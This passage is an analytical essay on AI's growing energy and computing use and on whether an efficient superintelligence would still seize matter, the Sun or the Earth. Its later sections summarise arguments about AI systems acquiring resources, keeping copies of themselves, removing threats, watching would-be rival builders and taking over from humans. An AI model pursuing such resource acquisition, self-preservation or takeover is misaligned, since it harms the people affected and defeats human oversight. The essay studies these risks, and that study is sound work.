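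Computing is the best example of efficiency gains nearly keeping up with growth in use. Eric Masanet, Jonathan Koomey and colleagues estimated in 2020 that data centres handled about 6.5 times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010, using only 6% more electricity. Much of the saving came from a one-time move of work from small, poorly run server rooms to very large data centres. Data centres' electricity use was already rising by the time AI took off, and Brookings estimates that it has grown 12% a year since 2017.

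### AI becomes more efficient and uses more power

AI of a given ability has rapidly become cheaper to run. The energy used per AI task has dropped at least tenfold a year, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 report from the International Energy Agency. Epoch AI finds that the cost of matching a given test score has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score.

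Most of this comes from software. Chaojun Xiao and colleagues proposed a "densing law", under which a language model's ability per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside it) doubles about every three and a half months, or grows roughly 11-fold a year. This "density" belongs to the software factor, a, and is not measured per kilogram. Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured "intelligence per watt", the accuracy of small models divided by the power they draw, and found that it rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7.

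Over the same years, AI companies added hardware much faster than the hardware improved. Epoch AI estimates that the power needed for the largest training runs grew 2.2-fold a year. Its *AI energy use* reports that the record for power at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Epoch AI also estimates that all installed AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

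In each row of the table below, two of the three growth rates come from these estimates, and the one in italics is calculated from the other two. The last column gives the share of growth in computation, measured in orders of magnitude, that came from better energy efficiency.

| | Operations per second, yearly growth | Operations per joule, yearly growth | Power, yearly growth | Share from efficiency |
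|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | *3.1×* | 1.4× | 2.2× | 30% |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3× | *1.4×* | 2.3× | 30% |
| OpenAI | 4× | *1.3×* | 3× | 21% |
| All installed AI chips | 3.3× | 1.3× to 1.4× | *2.4× to 2.6×* | 19% to 28% |

For the density claim to hold for power, the share would have to be above 50%. It is well below that in every row, and power at least doubles every year in all of them.

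Measured electricity use has grown more slowly than the last row implies. The IEA found that AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Some of the gap probably arises because companies install chips during the year, don't run them at full power, or put them in data centres that the agency doesn't count as AI-focused. Both estimates still show total use rising quickly.

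Counting software improvements raises efficiency's share of the growth in computing, but electricity use still rises. If the energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI-focused data centres used 1.5 times as much electricity, they could have done about 15 times as many tasks of the same kind. Efficiency would then account for 85% of the growth. The per-unit and density claims would hold for power, but the total claim would still fail.

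People gave AI harder work instead of asking 15 times as many of the same questions. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, less than a microwave uses in ten seconds. The IEA calculates that replacing every ordinary internet search with a simple AI query would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use. But generating video, reasoning at length or working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. A tenfold efficiency gain saves no energy per task if the typical task also becomes ten times larger.

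Mass is harder to track because companies rarely publish the weight of their hardware, but chip numbers are a rough substitute. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a presentation by the investment firm Bond, quotes an Epoch AI estimate that the leading AI supercomputers gained 1.6 times as many chips each year, and that each chip was 1.6 times as fast. If mass grew in step with chip numbers, added matter and greater computation per unit of mass would have contributed equally to the growth in computation. Chips and their cooling equipment also got heavier over the period, so computation per unit of mass probably contributed less than half. Epoch AI also finds that power per chip in training rises only a few per cent a year, so the 2.2-fold annual growth in training power means the number of chips used has roughly doubled each year.

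Smart's trend toward density is still visible inside the server cabinet. The power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects a further fourfold rise by 2027. But companies have filled ever larger buildings with these denser cabinets. In November 2026, the largest AI data centre could supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), more than the average draw of San Diego.

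### How strongly demand has responded

Total spending is a check on the elasticity. Spending is price times quantity, so it rises when the price falls only if demand grows more than proportionally. The IEA reports that major AI providers' revenue rose fivefold in a year while their number of users tripled. The cost of a given task was falling fast over the same period.

Installed computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year, while performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold. If cheaper chips were the only reason for the growth in capacity, a rough estimate of the elasticity would be ln 3.3 / ln 1.49, or about 3. The same calculation for Jevons's Scottish ironmakers also gives about 3. Both figures are too high, because railways also increased demand for iron, and AI models gained abilities that were unavailable at any price a few years earlier.

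Shortages affect the estimate in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply capacity. Slow grid connections and a shortage of memory chips limit what companies can build. Suppliers have responded partly by getting more from each chip. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

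The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, which is growth of about 14% a year. It expects use by AI-focused centres to triple over the same period, growing about 25% a year, half the rate at which it grew in 2025. Data centres would still use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. Epoch AI forecasts that the largest training runs will draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts by 2030.

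AI will also change how much energy everyone else uses. The IEA estimates that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, and that known uses of AI in industry, transport and buildings could save about 3% if widely adopted. The two effects are similar in size, and both are highly uncertain. Koomey and Masanet, in *Understanding AI Energy Use*, warn that many recent assessments of AI lack rigour. They consider AI's own electricity use the easiest effect to analyse, and knowledge of its effects on the wider economy to be still at an early stage.

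### Data centres in orbit

The shortage of power on the ground has led several companies to propose putting computers in space. A solar panel in a suitable orbit gets almost constant sunlight and needs neither land nor a grid connection. Google, which announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025, estimated that such a panel could produce up to eight times as much energy as one on Earth.

The first orbital computing projects were small. In May 2025 the Chinese company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched 12 satellites that can together perform about 5 quadrillion operations a second. If those are 8-bit operations, that is 0.4% of the computing power of one Vera Rubin rack. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single NVIDIA H100 chip, which later ran a small language model in orbit. On the ground, Epoch AI's *Introducing the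 AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts AI chips with the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s.

The proposals are much larger. ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab plan 2,800 satellites. Starcloud has described a 5-gigawatt data centre with solar and cooling panels about 4 kilometres on each side. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Google plans to start with two test satellites by early 2027. It calculated that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 per kilogram, perhaps in the mid-2030s, before the cost of launching such a system would be comparable to the energy costs of a data centre on Earth.

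These plans are an early case of rising demand pushing computing outward, and they came while efficiency was improving faster than ever. They do not yet involve using matter from beyond the Earth, since every chip and panel would be made on the ground. An orbital computer also has to carry its own power supply and radiators, so it does less computation per kilogram than the same chips in a cabinet on Earth. Companies might drop the idea if power on Earth became easier to get or launches stayed expensive.

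### Fixed goals and physical limits

Elasticity depends on the buyer, and the buyers in these records were companies and households with many unmet wants. An AI system with a fixed task might have no use for extra computation. If its job were to keep one power grid stable, and it already did that as well as possible, its elasticity would be zero. Every doubling of efficiency would then halve its use of power and mass, as in the first row of the elasticity table. None of the buyers of coal, silicon and AI had a goal that they could fully achieve, so their record is no reason to think that such a system would expand. It is also no reason to expect that a superintelligence would have a goal that it could fully achieve.

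Near the physical limits, the rebound effect would fade because efficiency would stop rising, leaving no further savings to set off a rebound. Resource use would then follow demand. The historical record comes entirely from a period when efficiency could still improve greatly, so it is weak evidence of how much an intelligence would want once that room for improvement was gone.

Even for ordinary buyers, an elasticity of 3 can't last. Spending that rose fivefold every year would grow from $100 billion to more than the world's yearly output within five years. Buyers who already spent everything they had on computation would keep spending the same amount as its price fell, which is an elasticity of exactly 1. They would use the same amount of power and matter however efficient their machines became, until they found a way to get more of both.

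## Why an efficient intelligence might still take more matter

As its machines improved, a superintelligence might eventually have enough computation, or it might always want more. That depends on its goal and on what it must give up to get and use each extra kilogram of matter.

### Goals that can be fully met

Suppose its only goal is to run 10¹¹ minds like ours at ordinary human speed, roughly as many as all the people who have ever lived. Forethought's figure of 10²⁴ operations for a lifetime's learning, spread over about 30 years, comes to 10¹⁵ operations per second for each mind. The whole population then needs

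C = 10¹¹ × 10¹⁵ = 10²⁶ operations per second

and the mass that supplies it is m = C/κ. At 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second per kilogram, slightly more than the Vera Rubin rack manages, the computers weigh 10¹¹ kilograms, or 100 million tonnes. That is about 2.5% of the cement the world makes in a year. At 10²⁵, which is within the range of Drexler's mechanical processors, they weigh 10 kilograms.

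The smaller machine gets heavier once it includes radiators. If each operation erased 250 bits at the Landauer limit, the machine would release 72 megawatts of heat and need a radiator made of about 3.4 tonnes of kitchen foil to stay at 300 kelvin in space. It would still be 30 million times lighter than the first machine. It would also use far less power than today's racks, which would need about 19 terawatts for the same work, nearly as much as humanity uses in total.

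The mass would still fall even if the goal became much more demanding. If all the minds ran a million times faster, the processors would weigh 10,000 tonnes and the radiators 3.4 million tonnes, about a thirtieth of the original 100 million. But if the number of minds doubled every year, the growth would cancel the gain of ten orders of magnitude in 33 years, so total mass falls in this example only because the goal stops growing.

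An agent with a goal that looks limited can still keep using resources. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of an agent built to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there really were 32, then check again. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent will go on as long as nothing else offers it a higher expected value.

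An agent with a limited goal may keep using matter to check that it has achieved the goal. Suppose each check cuts the remaining chance of error to a tenth. If the agent counts each check as a loss of even 10⁻³⁰ of the goal's total value, it stops after about 30 checks. If it doesn't count using matter as a loss, it never stops. A limited goal therefore keeps an intelligence small only if using matter also counts as a loss, though the loss can be tiny.

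Telling an agent to aim for "good enough" may not help either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that a lazy agent could meet its modest standard by building a successor that isn't lazy. He also thinks that AI systems trained to solve hard problems will tend to be relentless, like the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn. A reader commenting on the essay in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* offered a counterexample (an ASI is an artificial superintelligence). HexHex, a program trained only to win the board game Hex, often takes a slow route to victory once a win is secure. Its developers' attempts to make it win faster either had no effect or made it play worse. So training can produce a system that stops optimizing once its goal is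 secure, at least in a board game, where the goal has a clear end.

### Why most goals favour both efficiency and resources

Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that nearly any goal gives an agent reason to gather resources and to use them well. *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) lists both drives. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrates them with a robot that wants only to win at chess. More computing power lets it search further ahead, and a better search algorithm lets it get more from the power it has. The robot has to find a better algorithm only once and then benefits for as long as it runs, so it should look for one early. It should also gather resources early, so that it can use them for longer.

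Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", an agent dividing effort between such projects should shift it towards whichever brings the greatest extra gain, until extra effort would bring the same gain in each. To increase total computation, C = m × κ, the agent would compare the effort needed to raise mass (m) by 1% with the effort needed to raise computation per unit of mass (κ) by 1%, because either raises C by 1%.

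A compact intelligence can usually gain computation more easily by adding mass than by getting more computation from each kilogram. Making a 10-kilogram computer one per cent heavier takes 100 grams of matter, while a one per cent gain in computation per kilogram might take years of research once such gains near their limit. The smaller the machine, the less matter it needs to grow by a given percentage. An intelligence that wants more computation therefore has a continuing reason to grow.

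Bostrom's "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals. These include acquiring more resources and developing better technology, which gets the same result from less material and energy. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence without rivals, which might seem to want only the computers needed to run its mind and perhaps a virtual world, could use extra resources to run faster or longer, create more minds, or build backups and defences. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to guard it and to work out how best to manage it.

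*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves that adding options can never lower the best result an agent can achieve, provided the agent gives up nothing to get them and the old options stay unchanged. Gathering real resources takes time and provokes responses from others, so the proof doesn't show that it is always worthwhile, or that an agent with nothing left to achieve would gather more.

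*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) builds on I. J. Good's result that free information never harms an agent that maximises expected value. The paper finds some support for resource acquisition as a general aim, but calls the connection tenuous because it depends on the assumption that money, energy and computing power help with any goal.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises the question of how much an agent would take. Most people pursue money at times, but this tells us little about how much they would take if they could. The convergence argument gives a superintelligence a reason to want some extra matter. To conclude that it would take a planet, we also need to know how quickly the value of extra matter falls as it acquires more.

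### The value of the next kilogram

Better machines get more computation from each new kilogram of matter, which makes it more valuable. But the intelligence already has more computation, so it may need the additional computation less.

Let V(C) be the value that an intelligence gets from total computation C, and V′(C) the value of one more operation per second. One more kilogram adds κ operations per second, so its value is

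κ × V′(κm)

Suppose V′ falls in proportion to 1/C^θ, where θ (theta) measures how quickly extra computation loses its value. The next kilogram is then worth an amount proportional to

κ^(1−θ) / m^θ

A rise in density makes the next kilogram more valuable if θ is below one and less valuable if θ is above one. The rebound effect has the same threshold, because 1/θ is the elasticity ε. The table shows what happens if density rises ten-billion-fold and the cost of a kilogram stays the same.

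| Returns to computation | θ | Value of one more kilogram, at the old mass | Mass the intelligence would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 10 billion times as much | all it can reach |
| Square root | 0.5 | 100,000 times as much | 10 billion times as much |
| Logarithmic | 1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Steeply falling | 2 | one ten-billionth | 1/100,000 |
| Fixed target, already met | – | nothing | one ten-billionth |

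If returns to computation are constant, an intelligence values every operation equally, so each rise in κ gives it more reason to gather matter, including the Sun's. *On Eating the Sun* describes the Sun as the most "nutritious" object nearby because Lloyd's limit on computation is proportional to mass, and the Sun holds nearly all the mass within four light years.

The last column changes if matter gets cheaper. Write q for the cost of a kilogram. The intelligence adds matter until the next kilogram is worth only q, which gives

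m ∝ κ^(1/θ − 1) / q^(1/θ)

With logarithmic returns, mass is proportional to 1/q and does not depend on κ, so halving the cost of matter doubles the amount used. With θ = 2, mass is proportional to 1/√(κq), so the intelligence shrinks only if density κ rises by a larger factor than the cost of matter q falls.

Bostrom expects collecting matter to take much less effort once probes can copy themselves, and concludes that it could be worthwhile even if the value of additional matter were small and declining steeply. An intelligence that used matter extremely efficiently could therefore still collect a great deal of it.

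### Diminishing returns and restraint

Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, argues that advanced AIs would have little incentive to settle whole galaxies. Vallstrom defines diminishing returns strictly: the benefit must grow more slowly than any root of the resources, even the thousandth root, as a logarithm does. A square root grows too fast to qualify. Repeating the work any practical number of times does not change this, because a polynomial of such a slow-growing function also grows more slowly than any root.

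Many useful things behave this way. Studies find that people's satisfaction with life rises roughly with the logarithm of their income, and that research gets harder as a field advances. In computing, each binary digit added to a password doubles the work of trying every possibility. If computers weighing as much as the Sun replaced all of today's AI machines, with the same computing power per kilogram, they could search passwords only about 72 binary digits longer in the same time.

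Expansion can still be worthwhile when returns are logarithmic. Suppose an intelligence owns the matter around one star and values resources by their natural logarithm. It would lose about 10⁻⁹ units of value by using a billionth of its resources on probes, and it would gain ln(10¹¹), or about 25 units, by acquiring a galaxy of 100 billion stars. That gain is small relative to the matter acquired but far larger than the loss. People have likewise kept increasing output even though each extra dollar adds less to well-being. By Vallstrom's own figures, world output per person has risen about 15-fold since the industrial revolution.

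Impatience is a better reason not to expand. Bostrom notes that an agent that values the future less than the present would not stop expanding merely because the gains came later, since it would also discount the resources used for later probes. The delay between building a probe and benefiting from it still matters. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light takes 100 years to cover ten light years. For an agent that discounts the future by 1% a year, this delay reduces the value of a second star from 0.69 units to about 0.25, still far more than the value of the resources used for the probe.

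A fast mind might discount by its own sense of time. At a million-fold speed-up, the same trip lasts 100 million subjective years, and a discount of 1% per subjective year would reduce any conceivable gain to almost nothing. Such a mind would stay at home however easy probes became to build and launch. It would also have little reason to look after anything its home would need a century later.

Vallstrom also argues that cooperation should spread as wealth grows, because sharing becomes less of a sacrifice, and expects evolution to push AIs in the same direction. A hunter who makes a big kill gains little from keeping all the meat, and sharing it brings help when later hunts fail. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, hunters caught large game about once every 37 hunting days in the wet season.

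The human evidence that Vallstrom cites is mixed. In one experiment, wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did, and young Americans have become more cooperative over the past 61 years. But several studies of games in which one player divides money with another found that players offered a smaller share as the sum grew, and people in some experiments lied more when the stakes were higher. The hunters also share with people who can return the favour. A superintelligence with no equals would have nobody to fear or rely on, so this pressure would be weakest when it matters most to its neighbours.

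### Backups against local disaster

An intelligence with a fixed goal still has a reason to spread out, because a single compact machine is easy to lose. Omohundro argues that since damage is usually confined to one place, an agent will want to store its data and copies of itself in several places. It needs only a few sites if they fail independently. If each site has a 1% chance of being destroyed before the others can replace it, the chance of losing all six of six sites at about the same time is 10⁻¹², and a seventh would add almost no protection. An agent whose machines weigh 10 kilograms each would therefore have reason to build tens of kilograms of computers.

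The sites must be far apart to fail independently. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that a single planetary system is also one point of failure, so a rational civilisation would put backups around other stars. The paper reduces the choice to a condition:

pV > c

Here p is the probability per billion years of a disaster that would wipe out a civilisation living in only one place, V is the value the civilisation puts on its long-term survival and knowledge, and c is the share of its energy budget that the backups use. V and c must be in the same units to be compared.

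Sending probes to other stars would probably take very little energy and matter. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light carries 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, as much as the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre near the Earth in about nine hours. About 10,000 star systems lie within 100 light years. A civilisation that launched one probe a year could send one to each over 10,000 years, and the probes would weigh 100 tonnes in total. If each probe built two or three more from local material and those did the same, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

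A billion probes of 10 kilograms each would weigh 10 million tonnes, about as much as an asteroid 200 metres wide. That is a billion times the mass of the 10-kilogram computer at home, but still hardly any matter for a civilisation that can spread over thousands of light years this way. The backup argument therefore supports spreading out far more than it supports using more matter.

The paper argues that staying inward is strictly better than expanding only if more computation at home is worth more than backups at every level of resource use. That requires either zero chance of a local disaster or no interest in long-term survival. The paper considers the first implausible and the second coherent but unusual. It claims only that some civilisations would send probes, not that all would, which is again the universality objection to a galaxy full of inward-turning civilisations.

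The condition leaves out two risks. A backup may fail in the same disaster, for instance if the danger is a flaw in software that every copy shares. It may also create a new danger by turning into a rival. Write s for the probability that a backup survives and can restore what was lost, and r for the probability, per billion years, of a disaster caused by the backups themselves. The condition becomes

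(ps − r)V > c

Because c is so small, the decision depends almost entirely on whether ps is larger than r. A cautious intelligence could stay at home even if it faced real dangers and cared about the distant future. Bostrom similarly notes that a world government unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that would make rebellion easier.

Reducing one of these risks also increases the other. A probe that can rebuild a civilisation could also build an army, while a passive archive is unlikely to rebel but can't rebuild anything unless someone finds it.

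### Rivals

Omohundro gives another reason to take matter early, which is to keep others from using it. This could matter even to an intelligence that needed only 10 kilograms, because it might worry that a neighbour that wanted a whole star could overpower it after getting one.

A dormant probe might be enough to defend a planetary system against a slow rival. Suppose a 10-kilogram probe can double its mass every year once it wakes, reaching the mass of Mercury in about 75 years. If a rival leaves a star ten light years away at a tenth of the speed of light, the probe sees the launch after 10 years and has another 90 before the ships arrive. At half the speed of light, the warning lasts only 10 years, and the probe grows to about 10 tonnes in that time. An intelligence that fears fast rivals therefore has a reason to build up its strength in advance, which takes much more matter than leaving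 dormant probes.

Robin Hanson's paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons* describes what a race for unclaimed matter might look like. According to Hanson's summary, quoted in a mailing-list post (Blenkinsop 1999), selection may eventually determine how colonists behave at the frontier. The groups that put the most effort into moving on would be the ones found there, whatever everyone else preferred. The model predicts isolated oases like ours among large quiet regions with vast unused resources. Even a race might therefore leave most matter alone, since settlers in a hurry have little reason to use what doesn't help them leave.

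The discussion of Cannell's 2011 post includes a reply to the idea of a race, which is that groups would get more use from their unspent matter by pooling it in one black hole. N equal groups could dispose of N times as much entropy together as they could separately.

Groups gain from pooling their matter only if they actually bring it together, which could take millions of years and require an agreement that lasts as long. Light takes ten years to cross ten light years, so a group that broke the agreement would have a ten-year head start before others at that distance found out. It could also take matter that the others had left unused. Because pooling matter is such an advantage, groups have a strong reason to make peace, or to defeat one another if they don't trust each other.

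### Would it leave the Earth alone?

In an essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not leave us alone merely because the solar system holds so much more than the Earth, as some people hope. The Earth intercepts only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. For an intelligence collecting all of that light, leaving a gap for us would be like the businessman Bernard Arnault giving a stranger $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. The gift would cost Arnault almost nothing, but that alone would not give him a reason to make it.

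Yudkowsky doesn't expect trade to save us either. A superintelligence might gain more by taking people's land and sunlight than by trading with them, even though economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade when one is better at making everything. After cars replaced horses, many horses were no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

Yudkowsky's sunlight argument assumes an intelligence that wants all the Sun's light, and a compact one would not. A few city blocks of solar panels could power ten kilograms of computers that ran on 72 megawatts. Yudkowsky replies that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. The Earth would be safe only if every later superintelligence was equally modest, or if a modest one stopped the rest.

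Readers raised several objections in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*. Arnault has given away about $100 million, so it would have been correct to predict that someone so rich would spare something for the needy. People would also be asking to keep something they already have, which may be easier to grant than a gift. One reader compared the Earth to a national park, and another pointed out that the intelligence would have the whole reachable universe as well as the Sun, so sparing us would take a far smaller share of its resources than Yudkowsky estimated.

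Others answered that caring a little might not be enough, or might go wrong. An intelligence might value human lives at a dollar each when oxygen and food in a dismantled solar system cost much more. It might also care about a distorted version of us and fill space with chips that imitate one part of a human brain. Yudkowsky clarified that kindness would be enough if it existed, but that the size of the solar system is no substitute for it.

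Leaving a gap in the collectors for the Earth's sunlight might not be enough to protect us. If the collectors orbited closer to the Sun than the Earth does, they would radiate their waste heat in all directions as infrared light. The Earth would then receive its usual sunlight through the gap and roughly as much energy again from the collectors, which would raise its temperature by about 50 °C. An intelligence that wanted to keep us alive would also have to shield us or point its radiators away from the Earth.

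Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* expects that if misaligned AIs seized power, the main threat to bystanders would be industrial growth, which could boil the oceans or strip the planet for materials. Keeping people alive would probably delay this growth by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a very weak wish to spare us could be enough. The essay estimates that such a wish is about 85% likely to exist, but that it could fail to protect people if the AIs were impatient, were racing one another, or never got round to acting on it. It puts the chance of human extinction after a takeover at around 25% and expects about half of all people to die.

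That reasoning applies to an intelligence that expands. One that stayed at home but kept wanting more matter would be much more dangerous to us, so turning inward protects bystanders only if demand for computation also stops growing. A civilisation that will settle galaxies would lose a negligible amount by sparing the Earth, but one that stayed in the solar system would give up half the mass of the four rocky planets. Cannell's cold, reversible computers would need little sunlight but a lot of metal, so they would leave the Sun shining and compete with us for the Earth's material.

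A compact intelligence with a limited goal might still interfere with people. People who built one superintelligence could build a second, and a machine weighing a few kilograms would be easy to smash. Bostrom expects agents with many different goals to have reasons to remove threats to themselves. The machine could reduce the danger by moving away, hiding, or watching everyone who might build a rival. Only moving away or hiding would leave people free.

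A superintelligence would also need time to become compact, and its mass could grow in the meantime. Suppose demand for computation grows tenfold a year until it reaches 10²⁶ operations per second, the amount that 10¹¹ minds need, while density and energy efficiency grow tenfold every two years. Starting from 3 × 10⁸ kilograms of AI machines at the Vera Rubin rack's density, the mass in use peaks after 2.6 years at 20 times its present level, or 6 million tonnes. At that peak, the machines draw about a terawatt, over a quarter of the world's electricity. The mass takes another 2.6 years to return to its starting level and reaches 10 kilograms about 20 years after the start.

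A higher target makes the peak much higher. If demand levelled off at 10³⁰ operations per second, the machines' mass would peak after 6.6 years at about 600 million tonnes, and they would draw about 95 terawatts, nearly five times as much as humanity uses now. The finished machine's processors would weigh only 100 tonnes, but anyone living nearby would first have to survive the years when it was still large.
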